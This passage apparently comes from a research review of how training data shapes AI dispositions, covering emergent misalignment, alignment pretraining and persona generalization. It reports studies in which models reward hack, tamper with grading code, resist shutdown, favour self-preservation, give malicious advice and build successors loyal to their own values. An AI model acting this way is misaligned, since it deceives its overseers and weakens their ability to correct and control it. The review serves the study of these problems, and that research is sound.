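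In a less subtle answer, the assistant, asked about its goals, said it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself. The small model's source was a page about servers for the game Minecraft, where players gather resources and defend themselves against hostile players. The large model's source was an article warning that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. That article explicitly describes how such a machine would behave, so the large model may have learned a claim about AI rather than an unstated theme.

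Grosse and colleagues think the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text, at a fairly abstract level. They found no near-identical sentences, although their word-based search would have favoured such sentences. If the assistant had instead planned how to survive, they would expect the top sources to include texts about complex plans, but they saw none. They call this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan could come from so many texts that none ranks high. They prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation.

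There are other reasons for caution. The assistant was fine-tuned, but the researchers calculated influence on the pretrained model, so they couldn't measure what fine-tuning contributed. The coffee article's influence score was 0.088, which means one more copy would make the answer about 9% more probable. Nobody retrained the model without its science fiction to see whether the answer would change.

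### Adding documents about AI

Hu, Wright and colleagues later did the reverse experiment, adding such documents, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They continued training several pretrained Anthropic models on text written by Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. One set of documents, about 150 million tokens, described a Claude that always reward hacks, and another, about 92 million tokens, described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

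The largest model reward hacked on 4.7% of test tasks before training, 9.1% when trained on the first set, and 3.5% when trained on the second. The first set failed to raise the rate in one model, and the second failed to lower it in another. Hu and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Haiku, realistic post-training. It stopped tampering with the code that graded its work, which it had done only very rarely, and most of the increase in deception disappeared. Slight increases in reward hacking remained, some of them too small to distinguish from chance.

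These documents came in one block at the end of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, spread theirs throughout pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, of which about 1% was synthetic text about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. One model's documents showed the AIs behaving well, and another's showed them behaving badly. The comparison models were trained either on data with the ordinary amount of text about AI or on data filtered to remove most of it.

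In each test question, the model had to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

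| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

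Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to unmatched questions and mostly survived post-training. The effect of bad examples is harder to interpret. Bad examples spread throughout pretraining moved the model from 45% to 51%, where picking at random would give 50%. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added only 500 million tokens of bad examples at the end, the effect was strong and part of it lasted. They trained each model once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

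The successful documents were mostly dense accounts of what an AI did and why, often in situations very like the test questions. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction that included an admirable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* that gave him a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well. This is some evidence against the idea that models absorb themes, because the stories come closer than the articles to conveying a character without stating it. The stories may have failed because so much of their text was plot and scenery, or because a model of this size couldn't apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a question about designing a successor AI.

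Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments, written to express a chosen set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, where they made up only about 0.5% of the tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than one trained without the comments. In their experiments with smaller models, third-person comments did hardly better than no comments on a test of the chosen values, which suggests that the first-person voice matters.

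The model improved on the dilemmas only if the assistant's answers in post-training expressed the same persona. But some of what the model expressed came from pretraining alone. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle, the model still cited it about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

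Minder and colleagues also found that comments added only near the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues' late documents worked very well. This may be because Tice and colleagues' documents dealt with the same kinds of decision as their test questions, including the unmatched ones, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less like anything in the comments.

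### Narrow training that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious advice or argued for enslaving humans in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions unrelated to programming.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice from the same fields.

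The effect extends beyond harmful behaviour. In a follow-up, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the models then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, describing the telegraph as a recent invention, for example. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details that matched Hitler's biography, none of which identified him on its own, and the model took on his persona.

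Such effects are hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a search program that found 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified the side effect 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Because the program searched for such datasets, their number doesn't show how common they are in practice. But they do occur by accident, and Ye and colleagues cite a set of business exercises that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

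### Is the model inferring an author?

The formula for averaging over authors suggests why fine-tuning on one topic can change a model's answers on others. Suppose the training questions ask for the names of birds in plain modern English, and the answers are names that went out of use long ago. Nothing in the questions suggests a nineteenth-century author. The model can learn each name separately, or it can raise the probability of a nineteenth-century author for every prompt, which lowers the loss on all the examples at once. If it does the second, its answers about inventions change too. Similarly, someone who quietly hands over insecure code is probably careless or malicious, so a model fine-tuned on such code may raise the probability of an author who would also give bad advice about other things.

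In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but the users in the training data said they needed it for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The result fits this account because a helpful teacher could have written the same answers.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive elsewhere. When the training prompt said that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated but was far less misaligned in other ways.

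Vetter and colleagues looked for the persona in the model's internal features. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to make an assistant drop its restrictions, and weakened features for refusing and for being an assistant. They then took a Gemma 3 model trained on good advice and artificially strengthened one feature, which responds to requests for an "evil" assistant. This made up to 62% of the model's answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced. Only about a fifth of the features they selected could produce misalignment like this, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

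As rival explanations, Ye and colleagues mention ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of a network's internal states, where training on one thing could shift whatever lies close to it. Under the persona account, the change should also appear everywhere, but it appears unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), when models were asked to tutor, those trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more than those trained on bad critiques, whatever the subject. That looks more like learning to do one job badly than taking on a bad persona.

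### Failed replications

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and reports that the effect ranged from strong to practically zero, with the two newest models least affected. All eight also became less coherent, so some apparently bad answers may come from damage to the model rather than a change in its character.

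Small details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment and found that a handful of good examples seemed at first to remove it, but most of that rapid recovery depended on the length of the answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how thoroughly the models learned the narrow task. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that the more strongly a model showed a trait in the area it was trained on, the more it showed the trait elsewhere. The relationship was about the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. On that evidence, traits do spread beyond the training area, but a study that trains its models only briefly or lightly could easily miss the effect.

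### What fine-tuning reveals about pretraining

Fine-tuning on insecure code is a poor guide to the effects of insecure code in pretraining. A fine-tuning set has thousands of consecutive examples that imply the same sort of author, so the model can improve on all of them by changing its default behavior. Pretraining data mixes text by careful and careless programmers, and by modern birdwatchers and earlier naturalists, often with clues to which is which, so the model does best by distinguishing between them.

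*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model with eight pieces of harmful advice in its prompt, without training it on them. The model gave misaligned replies about a third of the time when the advice was presented as the assistant's own earlier answers, but about 1% of the time when the same wording was presented as documents.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most activated the persona features, and found villains from fan sites, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such texts, tidied up but still in their human authors' words, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that run about a third of all answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0%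 in the same model. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only in the form of model-written questions and answers. This form could matter because it presents the words as the assistant's own, or because text written by a language model has some other property that raises the rate.

So a web page about a villain probably doesn't make an assistant villainous by itself, but the fine-tuning results do reveal something about what the model had already learned in pretraining. A list of old bird names contains nothing about telegraphs, so the model must have learned from its pretraining documents that the two belong to the same period. GPT-3.5 must have learned in the same way what people eat in the city it had identified as Paris. This is good evidence that models learn which traits go together in writers, though it doesn't show which documents they learned this from or how many they needed.

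The dispositions a model picks up in pretraining can also be unstable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the result switched repeatedly between the two from earlier to later copies.

A good default disposition also doesn't remove the alternatives. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on harmful advice, and all four became misaligned, including the one that had trained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs.
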